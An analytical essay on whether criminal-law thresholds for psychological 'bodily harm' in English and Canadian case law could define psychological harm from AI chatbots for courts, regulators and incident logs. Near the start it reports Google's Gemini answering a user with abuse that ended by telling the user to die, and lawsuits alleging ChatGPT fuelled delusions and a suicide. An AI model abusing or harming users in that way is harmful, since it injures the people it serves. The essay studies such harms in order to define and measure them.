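# Legal thresholds for psychological harm as models for defining harm from AI chatbots

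## The problem of defining psychological harm from chatbots

Chatbots are computer programs that converse with a user in ordinary language. Some, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, are general assistants, while others, such as Replika, simulate a friend or partner. Users and their families have blamed these systems for a wide range of bad mental effects, and anyone who wants to compensate people for those effects, prevent them or count them has to decide which ones amount to harm. Courts in England and Canada have long had to make a similar decision in criminal cases, about when a psychological injury counts as "bodily harm". Their answers are natural candidates for a definition, though they arose from cases of violence between people.

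Mild reactions to chatbots include the passing frustration and confusion mentioned in *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025). The paper also describes a nastier case, in which a user asked Google's Gemini a true-or-false question about American households and received a torrent of abuse that ended by telling the user to die. Users can also become dependent on chatbots. *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) describes some who tend to a chatbot's supposed needs at their own expense, and others who felt disoriented and distressed when a company altered the companion they had grown attached to. Delusions or mania that appear or worsen during heavy use are more serious. People informally call this "AI psychosis", though it is not a diagnosis, and Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*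 covers one lawsuit that alleges it. The most serious cases are suicides, such as the death behind a mother's claim in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*.

Most of the difficulty in defining psychological harm from chatbots lies between the extremes, with weeks of distress, lost sleep, and attachments that users can't or won't give up. The extremes are easy to classify because nobody disputes that a death is a harm, only what caused it, and hardly anyone thinks a moment's irritation deserves compensation.

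### What the line is for

A threshold is a rule that separates effects that count as harm from those that don't. Courts, regulators and people who keep records of incidents need one for different purposes.

A court deciding liability looks back at one allegedly injured person and one defendant. It has witnesses, medical records and time. If it wrongly finds an injury, the defendant pays damages or, in a criminal case, goes to prison. A strict threshold therefore makes some sense in court, even if it is expensive to apply.

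A regulator needs a threshold to determine when a company must act, for example by assessing a risk or changing a product. Much of this work happens before anyone is harmed, when there is no one to diagnose. A threshold that relied on diagnosis would therefore have to be based on how likely future users are to develop a diagnosable illness, since a duty that began only once the illness appeared would come too late to prevent it.

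A definition used to count incidents must, above all, lead two people who read the same report to classify it the same way. If the threshold is somewhat too high or too low, the counts can still show whether a problem is growing, as long as the threshold stays the same. A researcher or a company's safety team may have thousands of short reports, many with only a transcript attached, and they cannot apply a test that requires a clinical interview to a transcript.

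Suppose a woman has long conversations with a chatbot and then spends three weeks convinced that her colleagues are plotting against her. She sleeps badly and stops going to work, then recovers without seeing a doctor. A court that requires a diagnosis may have to reject her claim for lack of evidence. For a regulator, however, she is the kind of user a safety duty should protect, and an incident count that excluded her would miss a real harm. A good reason to refuse her damages may not justify leaving her out of the statistics.

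The three thresholds may not need to differ, and a single definition would have advantages. For example, a company could estimate its likely liability from its own incident counts. But a test that works in court won't necessarily work elsewhere.

### Assault, bodily harm and negligence

English law divides crimes of violence into levels of seriousness, which the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the body that prosecutes most crimes in England and Wales, sets out in *Offences against the Person, incorporating the Charging Standard*. The lowest level includes common assault, which means intentionally or recklessly causing someone to suffer or expect immediate unlawful violence, and battery, which means actually using unlawful force. Neither requires an injury, and both normally carry a maximum of six months in prison. An assault that causes "actual bodily harm" is a more serious offence under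 section 47 of the Offences against the Person Act 1861, with a maximum of five years. The next level is grievous bodily harm, which means really serious harm. A person who inflicts it while intending or foreseeing only some harm faces up to five years under section 20 of the Act, and a person who intends really serious harm faces up to life under section 18.

The guidance gives examples for each level of injury. Grazes and minor bruising point to common assault, damaged teeth or loss of consciousness to actual bodily harm, and injuries that require intensive care to grievous bodily harm. These examples were clearly chosen with physical assaults in mind, and none is a mental injury. The guidance addresses psychiatric harm in two sentences.

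The Court of Appeal's *Regina v Mike Chan Fook* (1993), usually cited as R v Chan-Fook, describes injury as "an element of aggravation in the assault". The assault established that the defendant had done something wrong, and "actual bodily harm" determined how serious the crime was. If the same term were used outside the law of assault, it would also have to help establish whether the defendant had done anything wrong.

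Canada grades assault in a similar way, but its Parliament has defined bodily harm in statute. Section 2 of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2015) defines it as any hurt or injury that interferes with a person's health or comfort and is "more than merely transient or trifling". Under section 265, a person commits assault by intentionally applying force to someone without consent, or by attempting or threatening to do so through an act or gesture. An assault that causes bodily harm carries up to ten years in prison under section 267. The most serious form is aggravated assault, which wounds, maims, disfigures or endangers life, and carries up to fourteen years under section 268. Section 269 creates a separate offence of unlawfully causing bodily harm, and its wording does not mention assault. This offence seems closer to a case of injury through conversation, but a prosecutor would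 still have to show that the conduct was unlawful on some other ground.

These are all crimes, which the state prosecutes to punish the offender. Negligence is a civil claim, in which an injured person sues somebody for compensation. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and caused the injury by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant does not have to prove an assault or any intent to harm, so negligence suits a complaint about a product better than the law of assault does. Tech Justice Law (2026), an American organisation that brings cases against technology companies, accused OpenAI of negligence in the headline of its October announcement of three new suits.

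Crimes and civil claims also differ in how sure a court has to be. In a Canadian prosecution for assault causing bodily harm, the Crown must prove the harm beyond a reasonable doubt, as Strategic Criminal Defence's *What is assault causing bodily harm?*, a law firm's guide, explains. English prosecutors carry the same burden. A civil claimant has only to succeed on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that the claim is more likely true than not. Imagine a court that thinks it about 70 per cent likely that months of chatbot use brought on a man's depression. On that point he wins his negligence claim, while a prosecutor with the same evidence loses. (The figure is only a way to picture the gap. Criminal courts don't put a number on reasonable doubt.)

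The threshold for harm, which defines what someone must prove, is easily confused with the standard of proof, which defines how firmly they must prove it. A loose definition of harm that a prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt may admit fewer cases than a strict definition that needs proof only on the balance of probabilities. A definition taken from criminal law therefore becomes less strict when it is used without the criminal standard of proof. An incident log, for example, may have no standard of proof, so the same definition could admit cases that no criminal court would accept.

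### Severity, diagnosis and function

Legal tests for mental harm use one or more of three thresholds. A severity threshold is based on how bad the harm is and how long it lasts. A diagnostic threshold counts mental harm only if it is a recognised psychiatric illness, as opposed to fear, grief, distress or panic. A functional threshold is based on how seriously and for how long the harm impairs a person's life, whether or not doctors have a diagnosis for it.

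The woman who spent three weeks fearing her colleagues probably meets the severity threshold, and she meets the functional one because she took time off work. She fails the diagnostic threshold unless a psychiatrist can diagnose an illness retrospectively. But the diagnostic threshold isn't always the hardest to meet. If a man's chatbot use brings on a mild but diagnosable anxiety disorder, and he manages it without missing a day's work, he meets the diagnostic threshold but may well fail the functional one.

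English criminal law uses a severity threshold, a diagnostic threshold and a rule about evidence, which have different origins. The phrase "more than merely transient and trifling" comes from R v Donovan (1934), as quoted in a later judgment on The National Archives website. The rule that prosecutors must call expert evidence of a disputed psychiatric injury comes from Chan-Fook, almost sixty years later, which the CPS cites together with R v D (2006). The Canadian definition has nearly the same wording as Donovan, with "or" in place of "and", but does not mention diagnosis or experts. A statement that the law requires "medically proven harm that is more than transient or trifling" therefore combines a phrase used in both countries with an English rule.

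### A missing definition in AI safety

AI safety specialists have no settled definition of psychological harm. Fearnley and colleagues explain that for decades, engineers working on the safety of aircraft or nuclear plants took harm to mean physical damage. Lawmakers have since added psychological harm, often without defining it. The paper cites the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, and many of the rules on social media as examples. As a starting point, it proposes aligning psychological harm with "emotional or mental suffering or distress". This deliberately broad definition includes frustration and sadness as well as new or worsened mental illness. The paper rejects a higher bar, such as a diagnosis, because it could detach the concept from what users experience.

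Fearnley and colleagues define harm so broadly that it covers almost everything, then use a risk assessment to decide which harms make a system unsafe. They consider a system safe if the risk it poses is acceptable, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A chatbot that often irritates people can therefore still be safe. The definition would be unworkable as a rule of liability, but they don't offer it as one.

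That seems right for engineers, but it postpones the question of severity. The worked example is a diagram of what might lead a chatbot to produce toxic content and what might follow from it, and the consequences include "major and minor psychological harms". Telling the two apart still requires a severity threshold or something like it. The definition is even less suited to counting incidents, since a count has no second stage in which to discard the trivial cases.

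Teo and colleagues, in an article still in press, make the more basic complaint that "We lack a theory of harm and benefit" for companion chatbots. They want an account of what is harmful about these systems, for whom and in which contexts. Such a theory has to cover benefit because some people credit the same products with relieving loneliness, and in some cases perhaps with preventing a suicide. Attachment to a chatbot is therefore not in itself a sign of injury, and a definition that counted all dependence as harm would include some people the product had helped.

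They also doubt that legal thresholds suit this kind of harm. The law handles "one-shot" harms, where an injury passes a defined line and has a traceable cause, better than it handles dependence, which builds up gradually and varies from person to person. The objection is fair, but it applies more to proving cause than to the threshold itself. A psychiatrist or an employer can often say that somebody is no longer coping without knowing exactly when it started, but it is harder to show that the chatbot was responsible.

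Mobley (2026) argues in *The Six Harms Doctrine* that the existing categories in tort, the branch of civil law that includes negligence, capture injuries from chatbots inadequately, and proposes six replacements. They include "attachment damage", an impaired capacity for human relationships; "crisis outcome", which covers self-harm, suicide and psychiatric crisis; and "vulnerable context exploitation", amplified harm to people in a compromised position. The first is an injury, the second an event and the third a fact about the victim, so the categories can overlap. A vulnerable teenager's suicide attempt would fall under at least two of them. A court could accept the overlap, but a tally of incidents would need a further rule to avoid counting the teenager twice.

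Courts have not supplied a definition either. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a review of the court record on an app maker's website, reports that as of 25 October 2026 no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Moen lists one substantive ruling. Several other cases settled without a judgment on what sort of injury counts. A search of news coverage found civil suits but no court that had applied a bodily-harm test to a chatbot. The search did not cover regulators' decisions. The lack of such cases is weak evidence about whether the tests would work, because the cases in Moen's review are American, and the parties to an American civil suit have no reason to ask what "bodily harm" means in an English or Canadian criminal statute.

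## How serious the harm must be: "more than merely transient or trifling"

The phrase comes from *Rex v Donovan* (1934), in which a man had caned a seventeen-year-old girl for sexual gratification. The Court of Criminal Appeal held that any consent she gave would be no defence if the blows were likely or intended to do bodily harm, so it had to say what bodily harm meant. It gave the term its ordinary meaning, which included any hurt or injury "calculated to interfere with the health or comfort" of the victim. ("Calculated to" is older legal English for "likely to".) The injury did not have to be permanent, but it had to be "more than merely transient and trifling".

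The judges were deciding when consent to violence no longer matters in law, not defining injury for every purpose, and nothing in the passage concerns the mind. But later courts quoted the sentence so often that lawyers began to argue over its individual words. In *T v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2003), a High Court of Justice case, a youth had kicked someone, who briefly lost consciousness. The youth's lawyer argued, citing dictionaries, that anything momentary is transient and so cannot be actual bodily harm. Mr Justice Maurice Kay disagreed. He said the words in *Donovan* were neither a statute nor part of the reasoning that decided that case. Besides, *Donovan* excluded harm that was transient *and* trifling, so the lawyer could not rely on transience alone.

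The judge preferred the Court of Appeal's explanation in Chan-Fook, which the High Court of Justice quoted. It said that the words "actual bodily harm" are ordinary English and need no elaboration. "Harm" means injury, and "actual" means the injury should not be "so trivial as to be wholly insignificant". This is a lower bar than Donovan's, and it sets no minimum duration. The two tests usually lead to the same result, as with a broken tooth, which meets both, or a light shove, which meets neither. They are most likely to differ when the harm is intense but brief.

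The meaning of Donovan's phrase may also shift over time. In *Regina v Boyea* (1992), the Court of Appeal thought that people generally accepted more vigorous sex, and more risk of injury from it, than they had in 1934, and that courts should read the phrase accordingly. This flexibility is useful in a criminal trial, where jurors apply the standards of their own day, but it is a problem for anyone counting incidents over several years. If people get used to being upset by chatbots, they may dismiss as trifling what they would once have reported, and the count would fall even though the effects had not changed.

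### The Canadian definition in three parts

Canada's statutory definition, in section 2 of the Criminal Code, has "or" where Donovan has "and". The other important difference is that the hurt or injury must be one that "interferes with" health or comfort, rather than one "calculated to interfere" with it. The interference must therefore have happened, and a likelihood of it is not enough.

A Canadian prosecutor must therefore prove that there was a hurt or injury, that it interfered with the victim's health or comfort, and that it was more than merely transient or trifling. When one person hits another, the hurt or injury is usually easy to identify, because there is a bruise or a cut.

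Interference with comfort is not hard to prove either. In 2010, the Manitoba Court of Appeal decided R v Moquin, a case about a man who had repeatedly attacked his partner. York University's *R v Moquin*, a commentary on the case, lists her injuries: a scalp that was sore for a few days after he pulled out some of her hair, a sore throat and trouble swallowing after he choked her, a bruised hand that she couldn't bend for about a week, and bruised arms. The trial judge decided that none of this was bodily harm. The appeal court disagreed, and held that a sore throat or a bruised arm can interfere with comfort even if the victim can still eat or use the arm. Section 2 therefore doesn't require a loss of function, so someone who is miserable but carries on working could meet it.

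The commentary also suggests that almost any contact rougher than a jostle would interfere with a person's comfort, so courts will spend most of their effort deciding whether an injury is excluded as transient or trifling.

The leading account of that exclusion comes from Justice Esson of the British Columbia Court of Appeal in R v Dixon (1988). In the passage that York University reproduces, Esson says "transient or trifling" refers to "a very short period of time and an injury of very minor degree" that results in very minor distress. Esson found it insupportable to call an injury transient because it lasted no longer than a month, and added that a short-lived injury is not necessarily trifling, since people often recover quickly from injuries that could have killed them. This reading is much narrower than the dictionary meaning of "transient" that the Criminal Law Notebook's *Definition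 of Bodily Harm*, an online guide to Canadian criminal law, takes from the same case. That meaning includes "temporary", which would rule out every bruise that heals.

According to the Criminal Law Notebook, the Ontario Court of Appeal in R v JA (2010) read the definition as excluding an injury only if it is both transient and trifling. The Supreme Court of Canada reversed the decision the following year, but on other grounds, so it did not reject this reading.

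The grammar of section 2 does not obviously support the Ontario court, since an ordinary reader might well take "more than merely transient or trifling" to mean that the injury must be neither. The headnote to the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Creighton* (1993) similarly refers to bodily harm that is "neither trivial nor transitory". But *Creighton* was a manslaughter case about what risk a reasonable person would have foreseen, and the phrase was a paraphrase of the threshold, so it is weak evidence that the court meant to settle how the two adjectives combine. The Court of Appeal for Saskatchewan's *R v Merasty* (2025) quotes an earlier decision of the same court, which cited JA for the view that the term excludes "only transient and trifling injuries". Canadian courts have thus read the "or" in their statute in much the same way as Mr Justice Maurice Kay read the "and" in Donovan.

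Moquin also stands for the rule that courts judge small injuries together. Each bruise may be trifling while the overall effect is not. The rule could help with chatbots, since a user may be harmed by hundreds of mildly bad conversations, none of which would be worth reporting, but the analogy is loose. In Moquin, each group of injuries came from an identifiable assault. Months of chats don't divide up that way, so anyone applying the rule would still have to decide whether the tenth upsetting conversation belongs with the first and whether the good conversations in between should count for anything.

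### How low the bar is

Merasty shows how little physical injury is enough to meet this threshold. In June 2023, in Prince Albert, Saskatchewan, Daniel Merasty punched a man whose bicycle he claimed as his own. The police found the man unconscious, then confused and dizzy, with a one-inch cut on his head. The trial judge accepted all this but convicted Merasty only of common assault. The victim had not testified, and the judge found no evidence that the injury had affected his health or comfort in more than a transient or trifling way.

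The Court of Appeal for Saskatchewan substituted a conviction for assault causing bodily harm. An injury that knocks a man out and leaves him bleeding heavily is obviously more than trifling, it held, and a court can infer the effect on his comfort from the injury itself, without medical evidence. The judgment lists other injuries that have cleared what it calls a "low bar":

- scrapes, bruises and pulled-out hair
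- superficial bruising and abrasions
- a sore neck, with other injuries that healed within a week
- several small injuries that were trifling separately but not together
- fainting after being made to stand under cold water

In another case the court cites, a doctor described the injuries as "not serious" and expected them to clear up in a few days.

The threshold is low, but exactly how low is uncertain. According to the Criminal Law Notebook, bruising alone is generally not bodily harm unless it is more serious, for instance because it lasts ten days or more or is on the face. That is hard to reconcile with a list that includes superficial bruising. The appeal courts in Moquin and Merasty both found that the trial judge had set the threshold too high, and in Merasty the core facts were not in dispute. Contested appeals are not a fair sample of all cases, and most judges may agree about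 most injuries. But if trained judges can reach opposite conclusions about the same unconscious man, we can hardly expect two people coding short reports of distress to agree more often without more guidance than the phrase provides.

### How psychological harm came in

Section 2 does not mention the mind, and at first some judges read "bodily" literally. *Interpreting the Criminal Code*, a 1989 comment by Sullivan, describes the trial of a man named McCraw, who had written sexually explicit letters to three people, telling each that he would have sex with them even if he had to rape them. He was charged with threatening "serious bodily harm". The judge called McCraw a creep but acquitted him, reasoning that the term covered only visible physical injuries, such as broken bones and torn muscle, which a rape does not necessarily involve.

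Sullivan thought the judge had taken the word "rape" out of context and that the letters, read as a whole, threatened whatever physical force was needed. On that argument, a court could have convicted McCraw without ruling on psychological harm.

The Supreme Court of Canada went further in R v McCraw (1991), where its definition of serious bodily harm expressly includes psychological injury. However, versions of the definition differ. The passage that York University reproduces from the Moquin judgment requires interference "in a grave or substantial way" with "physical integrity or well-being". It does not mention psychology, so a reader who relied on it alone could easily conclude that the court had left mental injury out. The court itself repeated a broader version in *R. v. C.D.; R. v. C.D.K* (2005), in which the injury may be physical or psychological and must interfere "in a substantial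 way" with the complainant's "physical or psychological integrity, health or well-being".

McCraw was about threats of *serious* harm. C.D. extended the point to bodily harm in general. Two teenagers had received custodial sentences, one after an arson and the other after dangerous driving. The law allowed custody only on certain grounds, such as a "violent offence", so the court had to define that term. It chose a definition based on causing, attempting or threatening bodily harm over one based on the use of force, partly because some killings involve no force, as when somebody abandons a small child in the cold. The court said the definition it chose "would include both physical and psychological harm".

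C.D. and McCraw are clear authority that psychological harm can be bodily harm in Canada, but they are much less helpful about what such harm consists of. Nobody in C.D. was said to have suffered a psychological injury, and the court had no reason to distinguish injuries from other bad states of mind. In McCraw the harm was only threatened, so the judges had no victim of a completed attack to assess.

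*R. v. T.F.* (2008), in the Youth Justice Court of the Northwest Territories, concerned a fourteen-year-old boy who had pleaded guilty to sexual assault for twice forcing a thirteen-year-old girl to have sex. As in *C.D.*, custody depended on whether he had caused, attempted or threatened bodily harm, and there was no evidence of physical injury. The Crown suggested that every sexual assault on a child meets this test. Judge Gorin refused to assume this because the Supreme Court had held in *R. v. McDonnell* (1997) that the Crown must prove psychological harm and that courts may not presume it.

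The evidence of harm was brief, and none of it came from an expert. The girl had written that after the first attack she felt very upset, cried, was confused about why he had done it, and was scared he would do it again. After the second she felt "pain all over her body", which she connected with feeling foolish and with her friends knowing and asking questions. In April, about five months later, she told the writer of a court report that she was doing okay and tried not to think about it. The judge found beyond a reasonable doubt that she had suffered psychological harm that was "at the very least, more than merely trifling".

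The result is hard to dispute, but the judge's treatment of the threshold is remarkable. He counted "strong negative emotions" as bodily harm without a diagnosis. (The Supreme Court later held in Saadati v Moorhead that negligence claims do not require a diagnosis either.) He had said that the harm must be more than merely "transitory or trifling", but he made a finding only on whether it was trifling. He did not determine how long the girl's distress had lasted, and that omission fits the reading that the Ontario court adopted two years later in JA.

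The ruling has limited weight as a precedent because it is a sentencing decision by a trial court. It also offers little guidance on how a court would treat the same feelings if something less terrible had caused them. The judge called the girl's reaction understandable given how invasive the assault was, and anyone would naturally take her account more seriously for that reason. If a user described himself in the same words, as upset, tearful, confused and scared, after a conversation with a chatbot, a court might be slower to call it bodily harm.

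### A bad night, three weeks of lost sleep and a panic attack

If "more than merely transient or trifling" means that an injury must be neither transient nor trifling, the injury has to be both lasting enough and severe enough to count. On the reading in JA, either is sufficient, so a brief injury counts if it is severe, as does a trifling one that lasts. This reading admits many more cases. The courts have not put numbers on how long or how severe an injury must be, and severity has no obvious unit.

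Three hypothetical people use a chatbot. Ana has an unpleasant exchange with it and sleeps badly that night. Ben becomes preoccupied with what it told him about his health and loses two or three hours of sleep a night for three weeks. Chloe has a panic attack during a conversation. For two hours her heart races and she believes she is dying, but she is fine by the next morning. We will assume for now that all three have suffered a "hurt or injury".

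| | Duration | Degree | If the injury must be neither transient nor trifling | If only injuries that are both are excluded (JA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's bad night | Very short | Minor | Does not count | Does not count |
| Ben's lost sleep | Three weeks | Minor to moderate | Counts if the loss is more than trifling | Counts |
| Chloe's panic attack | Two hours | Severe | Does not count | Counts |

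Ana's case is easy because it almost exactly fits Dixon's description of very minor distress lasting a very short time. Ben's case is fairly easy too. Three weeks is not transient by Dixon's standard, and Ben could cite Moquin to argue that the nights should be considered together, even if losing a couple of hours' sleep on one night is trifling.

Whether Chloe's case meets the threshold depends entirely on how "transient" and "trifling" combine. The best comparison is with the victims in T and Merasty whose attackers knocked them unconscious. Unconsciousness can last only moments, and courts in both countries have held that it is enough. If a brief but severe physical event counts, then on severity alone a brief but severe mental one should too. If an incident log used the statutory phrase without specifying which reading applies, coders would have to decide cases like Chloe's for themselves,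 and whether panic attacks were counted would depend on who read the report.

So the threshold can be made fairly workable. A log could use the reading in JA, set *D* at, say, a week, and describe a few levels of severity with examples. Coders wouldn't need medical training to apply it, but they would need to know how long the effect lasted and how bad it was. A transcript often won't show this, but a user's own report might.

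The assumption that all three had suffered a hurt or injury is harder to deal with. Suppose Dev finds his chatbot's flattery mildly irritating for six months. His irritation is trifling but not transient, so under JA the exclusion does not apply to him, and irritation certainly interferes with comfort. Read literally, the definition would make him a victim of bodily harm. No sensible court would accept that, but the natural reason to reject it is that irritation isn't an injury, and the words "transient" and "trifling" don't help explain why it isn't.

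Grief raises the same problem at the other end of the scale. A woman whose companion chatbot has been altered beyond recognition may mourn it for months, and may suffer more than someone with a mild anxiety disorder. Her grief ranks higher on duration and degree, but that does not settle whether it is an injury or a normal reaction to losing something she loved. Making *D* or *S* larger will not settle it either, because some ordinary emotions last longer and are more intense than some illnesses.

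The gap is hardly noticeable with physical harm, because everyone can recognise a cut as an injury and a court can go straight to asking how bad it is. With states of mind, the definition's three parts tend to reduce to one. Almost any unpleasant feeling interferes with comfort, and if the feeling itself is also the "hurt", only the exclusion of "merely transient or trifling" harm limits what counts.

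This difficulty arose in English law at the trial in Chan-Fook. According to the Court of Appeal, the judge told the jury, in terms very close to Donovan's formula, that harm need not be permanent or serious and that a hurt or injury could be one that interfered with a person's comfort "for the time being". Part of the harm alleged was that the victim had been in a nervous, perhaps hysterical, state. The jurors could use the formula to judge how bad that state was, but not whether being very frightened was an injury at all.

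## Psychiatric injury and ordinary emotion in R v Chan-Fook

The events behind Chan-Fook began in May 1991, when Jackie Fox's engagement ring went missing from her mother's house in Lewisham, south-east London. She suspected the lodger, Sidney Martins, a French student learning English, though the only evidence against him was that he could have taken it. The next evening the household lured Martins downstairs so that Jackie's fiancé, Mike Chan-Fook, and her brother could search his room. When they found nothing, according to the Court of Appeal, Chan-Fook interrogated Martins aggressively, dragged him up to his second-floor room and locked him in.

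Martins said that Chan-Fook had also hit him many times about the head, kneed him and threatened him with more violence. Chan-Fook denied hitting him, but admitted taking him upstairs by the collar and locking the door. Afraid that Chan-Fook would come back with a weapon, Martins bolted the door from the inside, knotted his bed sheets together, tied them to the curtain rail and climbed out of the window. The rail broke, and he fell into the garden, fracturing his wrist and dislocating his pelvis.

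A broken wrist is plainly bodily harm, but the prosecution did not claim that the assault had caused the fall. It relied on bruises to Martins's face, which the defence blamed on the fall, and on his state of mind as he put his foot on the windowsill. Prosecutors argued that even if nobody had hit him, the assault had reduced him to a mental state that was itself actual bodily harm. Their evidence was his own account of feeling abused, humiliated and very frightened, which no doctor or psychiatrist supported. The trial judge nevertheless told the jurors that a "hysterical or nervous condition" could be actual bodily harm, and they convicted.

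The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 1993. The judge had misdirected the jury by inviting it to treat strong emotion as an injury, and there was no evidence that Martins had suffered psychiatric injury. The jurors might have convicted because of the bruises, but they gave no reasons, so nobody could be sure. Prosecutors had not charged common assault as an alternative, so Chan-Fook was left with no conviction, although by his own account he had forced Martins upstairs and locked him in. The ruling did not mean that Martins was unharmed in the everyday sense or that Chan-Fook had done nothing wrong.

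### From the brain to a clinical condition

Lord Justice Hobhouse, who gave the judgment, reasoned that psychiatric injury can be actual bodily harm because a person's body includes the nervous system and the brain as well as skin, flesh and bones. An injury to the parts of the body responsible for mental faculties can therefore be a bodily injury.

That step alone would cover far too much, since every emotion involves the brain. Hobhouse also insisted that "harm" means injury. He thought the old formula about interfering with "health or comfort" encouraged juries to convict because an assault had made someone uncomfortable, even if it had not injured them. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, had already rejected a similar formula for grievous bodily harm in DPP v Smith (1961).

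Hobhouse then said which mental effects are not injuries. Actual bodily harm does not include "mere emotions such as fear or distress nor panic", or states of mind that are not evidence of "some identifiable clinical condition". Making the emotion stronger does not help, because he expressly excluded extreme fear and extreme panic. But an emotion can still be evidence of an illness. A man who panics once has not suffered an injury on this test, while repeated panic might lead a psychiatrist to diagnose a disorder, and the disorder would be the injury. (If the defence disputes the injury, the prosecution must call an expert.)

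The weakest step in Hobhouse's reasoning is from injury to clinical condition. The statute does not mention psychiatry, and someone could accept that discomfort is not an injury but still believe that months of terror are. Hobhouse relied on civil cases for this step, after dealing with a criminal case that pointed the other way.

### Miller and the civil cases

In R v Miller (1954), prosecutors charged a man with raping his estranged wife and with assault causing actual bodily harm. Mr Justice Lynskey threw out the rape charge because the law did not then recognise rape within marriage. There was evidence that the husband had thrown his wife down three times and that her acute distress lasted more than a day. Lynskey let the assault charge go to the jury, saying that an injury to her "state of mind for the time being" was actual bodily harm. The jury convicted the husband only of common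 assault.

*Archbold*, the standard handbook for criminal lawyers, summarised Lynskey's ruling in a single sentence, which treated any assault that left the victim "hysterical and nervous" as one causing actual bodily harm. The trial judge in Chan-Fook based his direction on that sentence. Hobhouse agreed with Lynskey that bodily harm is not limited to skin, flesh and bones, but rejected the language about injuring a state of mind as confusing and unscientific. He also pointed out that Lynskey had been deciding whether to let a charge proceed, not defining the offence, and that *Archbold* had distorted what Lynskey said.

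A decade after Chan-Fook, the High Court of Justice in T v Director of Public Prosecutions quoted Lynskey's passage from Miller and said that the magistrates had been right to rely on it. But the injury in T was a loss of consciousness after a kick, so the decision is poor authority for treating distress as bodily harm.

Hobhouse drew on the civil cases for a different way of describing mental injury. In *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, a mother learned at a hospital that one of her children had died in an accident, and saw her husband and two other children, all injured. She claimed for severe shock, depression and a change of personality. Hobhouse quoted Lord Wilberforce's remark in that case that what a person sees or hears can produce an illness as identifiable as one caused by a physical blow. He also cited *Alcock v Chief Constable of South Yorkshire*, which arose from the Hillsborough football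 stadium disaster, to support abandoning the term "nervous shock".

The boundary came from the Court of Appeal's decision in *Attia v British Gas Plc* (1987). Mrs Attia came home to find her house on fire because workmen had been careless while installing central heating, and she claimed that the sight had made her mentally ill. Lord Justice Dillon quoted the rule that such a claimant must prove "a positive psychiatric illness", not just grief, distress or another normal emotion. He admitted that the line might be hard to discern and a matter of degree. The court did not have to decide where the line fell, because it assumed for the purposes of the appeal that she was ill.

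*Chan-Fook* therefore took its definition of mental injury from negligence law, where the definition limits who can claim compensation. One careless driver can leave dozens of people grieving, and judges did not want all of them to have a claim. In a later civil case, *Frost v Chief Constable of South Yorkshire* (1999), Lord Steyn said that the law could not compensate for all emotional suffering, "even if it is acute and truly debilitating". The Court of Appeal quoted this remark in *R v D* (2006), which kept the *Chan-Fook* line in criminal law. The need to limit compensation is a good reason to exclude some severe suffering from negligence claims, but it matters little to a researcher who is only counting incidents.

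### The overlap with assault

Hobhouse also had a reason from criminal law itself. Making someone expect immediate violence is already an assault, and people who expect violence are usually frightened. If that fear counted as actual bodily harm, most assaults of this kind would become the more serious offence even though nothing else had happened, and the distinction between the two offences would be, in Hobhouse's word, "academic" in many cases.

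This is a strong argument for leaving out the fear that an assault normally causes, but it doesn't justify all of Chan-Fook's exclusions. Martins also felt humiliated, and humiliation is not part of the definition of assault. A court could also have kept the offences apart without requiring a diagnosis, for example by requiring fear that lasted for weeks or kept the victim from working. Most assaults would still have remained in the lower category.

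The argument is even weaker when applied to a chatbot user who is grieving or humiliated, because the law has no lesser offence of upsetting someone by chatbot that a broad definition of harm might make redundant.

Herring (2020) offers two wider explanations for why criminal law punishes the slightest unwanted touch but ignores hurt feelings unless they amount to a disorder. Emotional distress is hard to prove, and people often have good reasons for causing it, as when a teacher tells a student that an essay is poor. A chatbot can also be justified in causing distress, since telling a user to see a doctor about a lump will probably frighten him. But this is better treated as a question about whether the chatbot behaved badly than about whether the user suffered. In a case of assault causing actual bodily harm, conduct is judged separately because the prosecution must prove an assault as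 well as harm. People using an incident log that records only harm would need another way to judge the chatbot's conduct.

### Silent calls and stalking

The House of Lords could have overruled the Court of Appeal's decision in Chan-Fook four years later, when it heard two cases in which men had made women ill without touching them.

Robert Ireland made silent telephone calls to three women over about three months in 1994, mostly at night. One woman received fourteen within an hour. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v Ireland* (1996), a psychiatrist found that one woman had palpitations, trouble breathing and cold sweats so intense that she had difficulty leaving home or answering the telephone. Another was anxious, tearful, dizzy and constantly on edge, and could not sleep. The third had stress, insomnia and a skin condition brought on by nerves. Ireland pleaded guilty to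 three counts of assault causing actual bodily harm and received three years in prison.

Burstow could not accept that a woman had ended their relationship. Over the eight months in 1995 covered by the charge, he made silent and abusive calls, left offensive cards in her street, turned up at her home and workplace, secretly photographed her and her family, and sent her a menacing note. She feared that he would attack her, and a consultant psychiatrist said she had a severe depressive illness. He pleaded guilty to inflicting grievous bodily harm after the trial judge ruled that the offence did not require physical violence. He too was sentenced to three years.

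In the House of Lords case *R v. Burstow, R v. Ireland* (1997), both defendants' lawyers argued that a Victorian statute about bodily harm could not cover psychiatric illness. Lord Steyn accepted that legislators in 1861 would not have had such illness in mind, but he treated the Act as "always speaking", which means that courts interpret its words in light of current knowledge. The House of Lords upheld *Chan-Fook* and held that "bodily harm" includes recognisable psychiatric illness in all the main offences under the Act, from actual bodily harm to the most serious form of grievous bodily harm.

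Lord Steyn distinguished neuroses, by which he meant anxiety disorders and depressive disorders, from "simple states of fear, or problems in coping with every day life". Telling them apart in a particular case was a matter of psychiatric judgment. He added that neurotic illnesses affect the central nervous system because emotions such as fear and anxiety are brain functions. This supports calling the illnesses "bodily", but ordinary fear is also a brain function, so only the diagnosis distinguishes it from a neurosis.

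The House of Lords also distinguished the victims' fear from their illness. Lord Hope agreed with Ireland's lawyer that the Court of Appeal had appeared to equate expecting violence with suffering psychiatric injury, and said this would be wrong. The women's expectation of violence could make the calls an assault, but a conviction for causing actual bodily harm also required an illness.

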